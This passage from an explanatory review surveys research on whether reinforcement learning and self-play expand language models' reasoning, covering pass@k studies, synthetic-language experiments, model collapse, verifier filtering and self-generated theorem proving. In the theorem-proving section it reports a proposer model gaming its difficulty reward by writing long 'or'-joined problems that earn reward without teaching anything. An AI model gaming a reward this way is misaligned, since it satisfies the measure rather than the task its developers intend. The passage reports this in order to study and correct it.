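Yue and colleagues found such crossings throughout their tests. They compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B) with RLVR-trained versions that other teams had released. Their six mathematics benchmarks ranged from GSM8K's school-level problems to the 2024 AIME. The base models overtook the trained ones at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for coding problems and for mathematics problems with pictures, though those comparisons started from instruction-tuned models.

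The trained models also solved few problems that their base models did not. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a batch of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and its base model had solved all but one of those.

With many attempts, a model can also guess the right answer by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that looked easy to guess, then read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest ones left. The base model had solved seven of these. It had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once in five of them, and a sixth was ambiguous. Guessing can't explain the coding results either,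 because a program has to pass every test.

Longer training made the pattern stronger. Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
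| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Some of this decline probably comes from training too long on too little data. Each step used 128 problems, so each of the 2,000 training problems came up nearly 30 times. After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, which suggests the model was partly memorising. The choice of algorithm mattered little. Six algorithms more than doubled pass@1 on new problems but left pass@256 within about two points of the base model's, sometimes slightly above it.

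Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning did consistently better than its base model, even when both were allowed many attempts. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that imitating a stronger model can add new reasoning abilities.

Their explanation starts from the exploration problem, which is that a model can't be rewarded for a solution it never samples. Pretraining eases this problem, but they think it also limits the model. Nearly every answer that departs from the base model's habits is nonsense and fails, so training pushes the model back towards those habits. A Go program can try unusual moves more easily because it has only a few hundred possible moves at a time.

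In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on a set of 500 MATH problems rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points when the rewards were correct. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so it can't have taught the model any mathematics. Training must have strengthened useful habits from pretraining. Other model families often gained little or nothing from random rewards. This is a reason for caution about the self-play results, since most of those experiments also started from Qwen models.

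In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning changes a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into features that people can often interpret. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened features for formatting, such as paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the marks around formulas.

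The test scores are consistent with this. The reward required the model to put its answer in a marked place. When Du and colleagues graded the answers by that rule, training raised accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%. When they accepted a correct answer anywhere in the text, training raised accuracy only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Adding the strengthened features directly to the base model's internal activity, without training, raised its score under the strict rule to 19.2%.

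Du and colleagues then took 29 GSM8K problems that a related base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had got wrong and its trained version had got right. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. But these problems were already within its ability, since it solved them 23.5% of the time on a single attempt. The result shows what a short training run on school-level problems does to a small model, but it provides little evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves.

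Two of their other results are less favourable to the sceptics. When they trained the first model for 2,000 more steps, accuracy under the lenient rule rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, a gain that formatting can't explain. They also showed a base model a few worked examples in its prompt, which can bring out existing ability without training. On GSM8K, this raised the score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH problems, the examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, but training raised it to 61.4%.

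### Starting from zero successes

The first well-known reply to the sceptics was that they had stopped training too early. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, puzzles and other tasks. They kept the penalty for drifting from a reference model, but periodically replaced the reference with a more recent version of the model being trained, so that the penalty didn't hold it near its starting point. The trained model solved some puzzles that the base model failed however many attempts it got.

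Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, accept this result but note that such a large mixture of training data makes it hard to tell why the model improved. They therefore built DELTA, a collection of narrow families of programming problems. One family comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. In a typical puzzle, the factory must accept every robot whose tape contains the sequence green, green, red, blue, blue.

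Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. By the rule of thumb, those 12,800 failures mean its average success rate was probably below 0.023%. Ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, as the sceptics' argument implies.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit. A factory that handled 6 of 10 test robots correctly earned 0.6, so rollouts that all failed could still earn different rewards, and GRPO had something to compare. Partial credit alone stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. But when they switched from there to the pass-or-fail reward, the model spent about 450 more steps solving less than 1% of the puzzles and then suddenly improved to nearly 100%. (The jump resembles what researchers call grokking, in which a network generalises abruptly after a long period without visible progress.)

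The sceptics are right that a model can't learn from rewards it never gets, but reinforcement learning can still take a model past what its base model can do. A better reward or practice on related problems can lead the model to its first successes. Training first on puzzles about repeated colour patterns led to success on the target puzzles, while training on equally hard puzzles that treated colours as binary digits didn't help.

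The recipe produced no complete solutions on a harder family of problems called PREPEND, although partial credit rose a little. In another experiment, the model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It solved 60–70% of problems that combined skills it had practised separately, such as simulating a moving box and simulating gravity, up from almost none. It stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of idea, such as recognising a starting position from which the ball repeats the same path forever.

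Solutions from a stronger model can also supply the first successes. In Cai, Fang and colleagues' *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), the model attempted every problem 256 times at the start of each training round. The researchers then picked 20 problems near or just past the limit of what it could solve, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to them, and continued with GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models had risen by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. This method is partly distillation, which Yue and colleagues already agreed could add new reasoning, so the result is notable mainly because it took so few borrowed solutions.

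### Shortcuts in an artificial language

None of these experiments could show exactly what the base model had learned in pretraining, or what changed in its reasoning afterwards. In July 2026, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe of University College London described one that could, in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small model from scratch on an artificial language and then checked every step of its solutions.

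The language has 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one or more strings of two to six letters. In one version of the rules, *a* expands to *qs*, *q* to *nd* and *s* to *iq*. No two letters share a string, so the rules also work in reverse, and *nd* always contracts to *q*. Starting from *a*, three expansions produce *qs*, then *nds*, then *ndiq*. A puzzle gives the model *ndiq*, and it has to work back to *a*:

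- *ndiq* → *qiq*, because *nd* contracts to *q*
- *qiq* → *qs*, because *iq* contracts to *s*
- *qs* → *a*

Pretraining used long random sequences of single expansions and contractions, so the model never saw a step that combined two rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues then applied GRPO, with a reward of 1 for any correctly formatted solution that ended on the right letter. The model had 256 tokens per solution, which was enough at difficulty level 1 to apply one rule at a time. Each higher level needed one more step, so from level 2 onward the model had to find a shorter solution.

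The model could validly shorten a solution in two ways. A macro contraction, such as *nds* → *a*, combines several dependent steps into one. A parallel contraction, such as *ndiq* → *qs*, does independent steps together. The model could also write an invalid step, such as *nd* → *s*, which no combination of rules allows. The reward didn't check the steps, so a solution with an invalid step could still earn it.

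Before reinforcement learning, the model solved these shares of the test puzzles, with 16 puzzles at each level:

| Attempts per puzzle | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11.25% |
| 256 | 50% | 12.5% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 13.75% |
| 1,024 | 62.5% | 19% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 17.5% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model failed all of its nearly 33,000 attempts at the two hardest levels, so its average success rate there was probably below 1 in 10,000. Afterwards, it solved puzzles at these levels within 16 attempts, though its training had included only levels 1 to 3.

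The shortcuts appeared late. At first the model only got better at single contractions. Macro contractions began to spread around step 5,000 and outnumbered single contractions by about step 12,500. Parallel contractions spread later still. By the end, most of the macro contractions the model used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a set of reusable rules instead of finding new ones each time. A researcher who stopped training after a few thousand steps would have seen only the sharpening that sceptics describe.

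Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate its own successful attempts, which they sampled afresh as it improved. The copy learned faster at first, then levelled off while the model trained with GRPO kept improving, especially on the hardest puzzles. The copy produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid.

The reason is that a successful attempt can contain a bad step, and imitation copies the bad step along with the good ones. GRPO also compares successes with failures. In a group of $G$ attempts with $n$ successes, suppose that a certain kind of step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Leaving out details such as clipping, GRPO's push on that kind of step is proportional to

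$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Suppose an invalid step appears in one of two successful attempts and in both of two failed ones. Its frequency in the successes minus its frequency in the failures is 1/2 − 2/2 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the step less likely. A model trained to imitate only the successes learns to use the step, because half of its examples contain it. *DeepSeekMath* had reported that GRPO did better than imitating correct answers, and this experiment shows one way that can happen.

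Pretraining still made a large difference. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often one contraction followed another in the pretraining data. Models that had mostly seen contractions in isolation never reliably developed shortcuts. Such a model failed even when it had seen as many contractions in total as a more successful one. The base model needed practice at carrying a reduction through several steps before reinforcement learning could compress those steps.

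The token limit may exaggerate the change. With more tokens, the base model might have solved the hard puzzles one rule at a time. In that case, its score of zero partly reflects the length of its solutions, and the model may have learned to do a familiar job in fewer tokens. But the shorter procedures were absent from the pretraining data, and people also get better at mathematics by turning long derivations into single steps.

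The experiment also worked with an ordinary language model, Qwen3-4B. The model had to simplify logic circuits written in made-up symbols, so that it couldn't rely on formulas it had seen before. Abdulsalam and colleagues first taught it to remove one component at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the token limit, but few of the longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at the four harder levels with only 16 attempts, and every solution used a valid shortcut.

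The model learned to reduce "X exclusive-or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X, because anything exclusive-or itself is always false. It also correctly applied a closely related rule, reducing "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X, in 7 of 9 circuits, though training had never required it. But its learning did not extend to a rule with a different structure, that "(X and Y) or X" equals X, which it never used in the 11 circuits where that would have helped.

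### How small improvements multiply

Rewards on easy problems can change a model's chances on hard ones it has never solved, because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. The argument that unsampled solutions never earn rewards therefore holds only for a single problem in isolation.

Take a problem that needs ten correct steps in a row. If the model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem 0.1% of the time. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it solves the whole problem 35% of the time. No individual step is new, yet the full solution has gone from rare to common. How this looks in a pass@k test depends on the length of the problem:

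| Steps needed | Success at 50% per step | Pass@1,024 at 50% per step | Success at 90% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 100% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 63% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 12% |

The change to the model is the same in every row, but its apparent effect depends on the length of the test problems. A sceptic can correctly report that the base model could already solve all the five-step problems, while an optimist can correctly report that training made almost impossible twenty-step problems solvable. The result also depends on the number of attempts allowed. With a few million attempts, the base model would probably solve the twenty-step problem too. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts even random tokens would contain a correct solution, so they limit their claim to realistic sampling budgets.

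Wang and colleagues tested this explanation directly. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations in four invented puzzle systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. In one system, loosely based on the Enigma cipher machine, each state is three letters. The model combines two states by adding the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z. For example, ACZ plus BBC gives BDB.

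Although the training included no chains, 22.6% of the chains that a model had previously failed on all 128 attempts became solvable. Wang and colleagues defined solvable as a success rate of at least 12.5%, and the average rate on these chains was about 60%. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps also predicted its accuracy on whole chains fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

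Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations that they had previously done well, while Qwen mostly did not get worse. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so it can slightly reduce performance on one kind of problem if that improves performance more on another. That would also lower pass@256 for some problems, as Yue and colleagues observed.

Multiplying gains across steps doesn't help when a necessary step has no realistic chance of success. If nine steps reach 90% and the tenth stays at one in a billion, the model will still almost never solve the problem. This may be why Sun and colleagues' model failed on bouncing-ball problems that needed a new kind of idea, and why the circuit model never found the differently structured rule. In these experiments, reinforcement learning was good at combining and compressing skills that the model already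 had in some form, but much worse at adding missing ones.

### What happens over a long run

The answer can also depend on when in training a model is tested. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the same approach as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, in this case one with a trillion parameters. Pass@1,024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The researchers describe this as a phase of discovery followed by a phase of sharpening.

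In Yue and colleagues' run, by contrast, pass@256 fell almost from the beginning. Tang and colleagues' model was over a hundred times larger, and they gradually lengthened its answers and moved on to harder problems instead of repeating a small set. Size seems to have helped a lot. The trillion-parameter model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps, while a version with 104 billion parameters reached 71.7% after 5,200.

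Some of the early discovery may have been the model learning to format its answers. Du and colleagues found that about 86% of the strengthening of features in their small model happened in the first 50 steps, and that most of it concerned formatting. If a base model often fails to finish an answer in the required form, teaching it to do so could raise pass@1,024 without improving its mathematics. Tang and colleagues don't separate gains in formatting from gains in mathematics.

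They still insist that what a model learned in pretraining forms a "rigid upper bound", and that reinforcement learning can't invent a concept or proof technique that the pretraining data lacked. The levelling-off is consistent with this claim but doesn't establish it, because pass@1,024 can't go above 100% and will stop rising once the remaining problems are too hard to give any reward. Tang and colleagues say that training needs problems that get harder as the model improves. Progress can also resume after a flat stretch. For 450 steps, Sun and colleagues' model seemed as if it would never learn to build its factories, but it eventually did. On the PREPEND puzzles, however, the flat stretch lasted until training ended.

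## Do self-generated tasks keep producing improvement?

Most of the gains from self-set tasks came from short runs. R-Zero, for example, improved over three rounds, while a growing share of its labels were wrong. Self-set tasks can replace human ones only if the improvement continues. One old argument is that it can't, because a system that learns only from its own output has no source of new information.

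### Can a closed system create information?

The precise version of this argument is the data processing inequality. Let $W$ be something we want to know about, $X$ the data we have on it, and $Y$ anything we compute from $X$. Then

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing data can destroy information about $W$ but can't add any. If $X$ is everything in a model's parameters and $Y$ is the tasks and answers it generates from them, self-play can't teach the model anything about the world that its parameters didn't already contain.

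Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that by this standard AlphaZero learned almost nothing. The rules of chess and the training algorithm fit into a short program, yet running that program fills megabytes of parameters with knowledge of openings, tactics and strategy. They trace the problem to the assumption that an observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out perfect play from the rules alone, so a trained network would add nothing. Real observers can't, so the results of a long computation are new to them.

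A proposer can set a hard problem with a reliable answer by doing an easy calculation and asking the solver to reverse it. For example, multiplying the primes 83 and 97 to get 8,051 is much easier than factoring 8,051. The number determines its factors, so revealing them adds no information in the classical sense, but it saves a search for anyone who doesn't know them. Absolute Zero uses this approach when it runs a program forwards and asks the solver to find an input that gives the same output. Finzi and colleagues similarly conclude that the interesting synthetic data come from computations that are hard to reverse.

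They define a quantity called epiplexity to measure how much a limited observer can learn from data $X$. Among all the programs $P$ that can predict the data within a time limit, take the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

Here $|P|$ is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that the observer can extract. The remaining bits look random to that observer. Random digits and repeating patterns both have almost no epiplexity, because no program helps to predict the digits and a very short program fully describes the pattern.

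Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with cellular automata, rows of cells that are either on or off and change step by step. A rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state, so the pattern shifts one cell to the right and inverts at each step, and the models learned it almost immediately. Under rule 30, they made no progress because the outcome was effectively random to them. Under rule 54, which produces complicated but partly regular patterns, they kept improving for as long as training continued. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to apply. Computation can therefore produce a lot to learn or nothing, and a self-play loop has to generate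 the kind that models can learn from.

The rules of Go, a Python interpreter and the Lean proof checker can be used to check a model's guesses, but only when the answers follow from known rules. The objection therefore fails for Go strategy and theorems, but it still holds for facts that only an experiment can settle, such as the strength of a new alloy.

### Training on a model's own output

The practical worry is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' unfiltered output drift away from the original data and lose variety. Shumailov and colleagues showed this in 2024, as Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*.

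Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose 1% of the original texts use a rare construction. A sample of 100 texts will miss it 37% of the time. When that happens, a model that copies the sample's frequencies will never produce the construction, so no later generation of models can learn it. Larger samples delay the loss but don't reverse it.

Filtering out a model's bad output can help because the filter adds information from outside the model. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) points out that judging an example is easier than producing a good one. In its experiments on computing matrix eigenvalues and summarising news, even imperfect verifiers could prevent collapse.

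The filter has to select for something useful. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on generated text for ten generations. One version kept all the text, another kept a random 70%, and a third kept the 70% that a larger model judged most coherent and informative. The researchers measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. With no filter, this score peaked at 0.47 after three generations and fell to 0.31 by the tenth, and only the quality filter sustained it.

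But a model trained on data filtered by a verifier also learns the verifier's mistakes. Yi and colleagues analysed a simple case in which a model estimates some unknown numbers, generates data from its estimate, discards whatever the verifier rejects and refits to the rest. They proved that the estimate converges to the centre of the range of values the verifier treats as plausible. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimate converges, but not the value it reaches.

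Suppose the true value is 10, the model starts at 7, and the verifier's beliefs centre on 11. As training moves the estimate from 7 towards 11, the error falls from 3 to 0 and then rises to 1. Anyone watching only the early rounds would see steady improvement. The same process can still be very useful when the model starts far behind. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of filtered retraining, its digits looked about as sharp as those from a model trained on all 60,000, whereas without the filter its digits degenerated.

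### Filtering tasks and rewarding answers

In task-setting self-play, an outside check can be used to filter the proposer's tasks and to determine which of the solver's answers to reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied these two uses separately in *Survive or Collapse*.

The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver on Absolute Zero's task of predicting a Python program's output. With the filter on, a task entered the training pool only if it passed Absolute Zero's check that the program runs and gives the same output twice. With the filter off, any task in a readable format entered the pool.

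The researchers based the solver's reward on either Python's output or agreement among 16 attempts. With agreement, the reward for an answer was the fraction of attempts that matched it. The proposer received a higher reward for harder tasks, and the researchers measured difficulty against either Python's output or the answer the proposer claimed was right.

They repeated the experiment with a small artificial language of 15 operations, such as adding, taking a maximum or choosing between two values. Every valid expression in it gives exactly one whole number. These are the accuracies of all seven set-ups on new problems:

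| Filter | Proposer's difficulty measured against | Solver rewarded for | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Python or interpreter | Correct output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Python or interpreter | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Its own claimed answer | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Python or interpreter | Correct output | 0.2% | 50% |
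| Off | Its own claimed answer | Correct output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Python or interpreter | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Its own claimed answer | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

On the Python task, every run with the filter learned and every run without it collapsed, whatever the reward.

Where the solver earned its reward by agreement, training could reinforce wrong answers. Suppose the right answer is 12, but ten of the 16 attempts give 13 and the other six give 12. Each wrong attempt earns 10/16, or 0.63, and each right one earns 6/16, or 0.38, so GRPO makes the wrong answer more likely. Once all 16 attempts give 13, they all earn the full reward of 1 with an accuracy of zero. Every advantage is then zero, so the reward can't move the model back toward 12. In the unfiltered Python runs, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy reached nearly 1.0, its maximum, within about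 200 steps.

A solver rewarded for predicting Python's actual output can't earn anything by agreeing on a mistake, but without the filter it still failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output could change between runs. For example, Python can print the members of a set in a different order each time it runs, so even a perfect solver couldn't reliably predict the output. As such programs filled the pool, the reward stopped providing useful information.

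The artificial language has no ambiguous programs, so this failure can't occur there. Solvers rewarded for correct output stayed close to their starting accuracy of 53% without the filter, while those rewarded for agreement still got much worse. (The test had only 150 problems per run, so differences of a few points don't mean much.)

Pu and colleagues conclude that controlling which tasks enter the pool matters more than refining the reward. The Python results support this, but the filter executes every program in Python. The training runs that used agreement as the reward therefore still depended on an outside check, applied to the tasks instead of the answers. A model that wrote word problems would need another way to recognise a sound question.

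Pu and colleagues also found that, without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster when Python measured the difficulty of the proposer's tasks than when the proposer relied on its own claimed answers. They suggest that the proposer writes cleaner tasks when Python measures difficulty, and that the solver's attempts agree more easily on those tasks. But the same pairing reached 67% when the filter admitted only clean tasks, so clean tasks alone can't explain the collapse.

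Small errors in the filter are also easy to miss. When it let through 5% of the programs that should have failed, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new problems fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. With 20% getting through, accuracy on new problems was still 65.1%. At 40% it was 0.4%, but an average over several kinds of test remained slightly above its starting level, so a developer who checked only that average would have missed the collapse.

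Even a strict filter didn't keep the model improving indefinitely. Progress was fast for about 160 steps, while the proposer was still contributing new problems. It then slowed as the solver practised on stored ones, and stopped around step 440. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool. Loosening the filter after 150 steps to let in more tasks made results worse.

### When proposers write needlessly complicated problems

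A task can be valid and suitably difficult but still not worth practising. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using theorem proving in Lean, where the checker rejects incorrect proofs. Their run was much longer than those in most earlier work.

In one experiment, researchers gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter prover, a fixed set of 3,323 problems to solve. For each problem the prover hadn't yet solved, a proposer wrote a related but simpler one, and the prover made eight attempts at each. As in Absolute Zero, the proposer earned a higher reward for harder problems and none for impossible ones. It also earned none for the easiest 30% of each batch.

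With only this reward, the proposer gradually learned to write long statements made of claims joined by "or". Such statements can be harder to prove without being deeper, because the provable part is hidden among irrelevant alternatives. More than 80% of its problems eventually had this form, compared with under 10% of the original set, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver could prove enough of them for the proposer to keep earning rewards, but they did little to help it solve the original problems.

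Bailey and colleagues therefore added a third role, the Guide, in which a copy of the starting model scores each new problem on how closely it relates to its target and how cleanly it is stated. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the difficulty reward, so the proposer earns little for a messy problem even if its difficulty is perfect. With the Guide, the new problems stayed about as short as the originals. For one target, a theorem about a triangle, the proposer wrote a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, which is a natural step in a proof by cases.

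The researchers compared methods by counting the problems each had solved at least once, then fitting the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues used for reinforcement learning to those counts. The fitted curve for self-play with the Guide levels off 7% higher than the one for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of these problems than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover did with four attempts per problem.

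The comparison between the two models is uneven because the small one used about 1,900 attempts per problem, including its practice on related problems, while the large one had four. The proofs the small model found are still just as valuable, but the comparison doesn't show that it is a better prover in general. A more informative result is that self-play, after 8 million attempts, had solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved in 4 million.

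The Guide contributed fairly little. The fitted limit was 67.1% with it and 65.5% without it, and fitting the curve to different parts of the data could shift a limit by 1.1%. Showing the proposer the unsolved problems mattered more. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide and also stopped showing the proposer these problems, it still wrote plenty of difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. A proposer that saw the unsolved problems but didn't learn helped at first, until the solver mastered the kinds of problem that proposer could write.

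The solver can also stop the loop. When trained with another algorithm, it soon gave almost the same answer on every attempt at a problem, so it nearly always solved the problem or nearly always failed. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning.

A fitted limit of 67.1% means the curve is flattening with about a third of the problems unsolved. A larger model or a better Guide might raise the limit, but the run doesn't show indefinite improvement.

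### Measuring whether anything is left to learn

Improvement can also stall when tasks look new but exercise the same skills. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that this happened increasingly with R-Zero's questions. For example, a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits shares few words with one about the wheels of different vehicles, but the same equations solve both. R-Zero's penalty for similar wording doesn't catch this kind of repetition, and it ignores questions from earlier rounds.

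Li and colleagues used a coding model to turn each question into a short program for solving it, then penalised questions whose programs resembled earlier ones. This kept Qwen3-4B-Base improving for five rounds, while R-Zero usually stalled or declined after three. In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) instead divided mathematics into 128 topic areas and gave the proposer extra reward for questions in neglected areas. The topic areas came from about 12,500 problems in the MATH training set, so people still indirectly decided what the model should cover.

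Two groups have tried to measure directly whether a loop is still producing anything to learn, though they define "learnable information" differently. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, use epiplexity. They estimate it by training a model on the generated data and adding up

$$\sum_i \left(\log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right)$$

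where $Z_i$ is the $i$-th piece of data, $P_i$ is the model just before it sees that piece, and $P_M$ is the fully trained model. Suppose three pieces cost the model 5, 3 and 2 bits when it first sees them, and 2 bits each after training. The sum is 10 − 6 = 4 bits. If the data were random, each piece might cost 5 bits before and after, and the sum would be zero.

In a small experiment with Absolute Zero's three types of coding task, the amount of learnable structure in the tasks fluctuated sharply during self-play instead of rising. Tasks that involved writing a program from examples contained much more to learn than those that involved predicting a program's inputs or outputs. As solvers got larger, they found more structure up to a point and then less, which Liu and colleagues attribute to memorisation.

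The researchers argue that lasting improvement needs a proposer and verifier that improve along with the solver, a growing model or reasoning budget, and new material from outside. These are proposals, and the experiment didn't test a system with all three. The researchers also acknowledge that data can contain a lot of structure that is useless for the task.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, measure novelty between rounds instead. They train a small language model on the questions and answers from one round, then check how much worse it predicts those from the next. If $p_{t-1}$ and $p_t$ are the distributions of text in the two rounds, and the small model fits the earlier one perfectly, the difference is

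$$C_t = D_{\text{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) + H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1})$$

The first term measures how far the new text has moved from the old, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of variety. $C_t$ is zero if the two rounds contain the same kind of text.

When Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds, $C_t$ reached about zero in round 3. Accuracy peaked one round later and eventually fell a long way:

| Round | Accuracy on one attempt | Solved in at least one of 8 attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
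|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

By the end, the model had fewer ways of solving each problem and succeeded less often with them. This is worse than the sharpening that sceptics describe in RLVR, where the model keeps its gain in single-attempt accuracy.

For all six methods tested, including Absolute Zero and R-Diverse, accuracy rose, levelled off and then declined within 15 rounds. $C_t$ always dropped below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping training once $C_t$ had stayed below that level for two rounds in a row raised the average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a percentage point below that of the best checkpoint chosen in hindsight.

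$C_t$ is a useful warning sign, but calling it "learnable" overstates what it measures. A round of new nonsense would score highly because the small model would predict it poorly. $C_t$ can also be zero while the text is changing, if a loss of variety exactly offsets the shift. Epiplexity handles nonsense better because it measures only what a model learns.

### A theory of endless theorem proving

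There are infinitely many true mathematical statements, so a prover might in principle keep learning forever. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) worked out conditions under which it would.

They picture theorems as points in a network, with links between theorems that are about equally hard for any prover of the kind in question. Their main result rests on five assumptions:

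- The prover starts with some theorems whose proofs it knows.
- After training on theorems with known proofs, it can prove nearly all theorems of the same kind with a success rate of at least $p$.
- Success rates on linked theorems differ by at most $p/2$.
- The proposer can find the theorems linked to any given one.
- The network is infinite and well connected, so any finite group of theorems has many links leading out of it.

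The prover succeeds on a known theorem with probability at least $p$, so it succeeds on a neighbouring one with probability at least $p/2$. With enough attempts it finds a proof, and the checker confirms it. Training on that proof raises the success rate on such theorems to $p$, and the prover can then repeat the process on their neighbours.

Let $\kappa$ be the largest possible ratio of all the link ends in a finite group to the links that leave it, and let $\epsilon$ be the share of theorems on which training fails. Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the prover can prove after $t$ rounds is, with high probability, at least a constant times

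$$\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1 - 1/(2\kappa^2)}\right)^{2t}$$

In a network that branches like a tree, with three links at every theorem, $\kappa$ is 3. If training fails on 1% of theorems, the guaranteed number grows by about 10% per round, or a hundredfold in 50 rounds. If it fails on more than 1/18 of them, about 5.6%, the bound shrinks and guarantees nothing. If the theorems lie along a line instead, only two links lead out of any stretch, however long, so the connectivity assumption fails.

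The assumption about neighbours is the demanding one. It rules out a sudden jump in difficulty between linked theorems, and the connectivity assumption requires enough of these small steps to reach every theorem. In real mathematics, some theorems may not be reachable through any chain of small steps, much as Sun and colleagues' model never solved the bouncing-ball problems that needed a new kind of idea.

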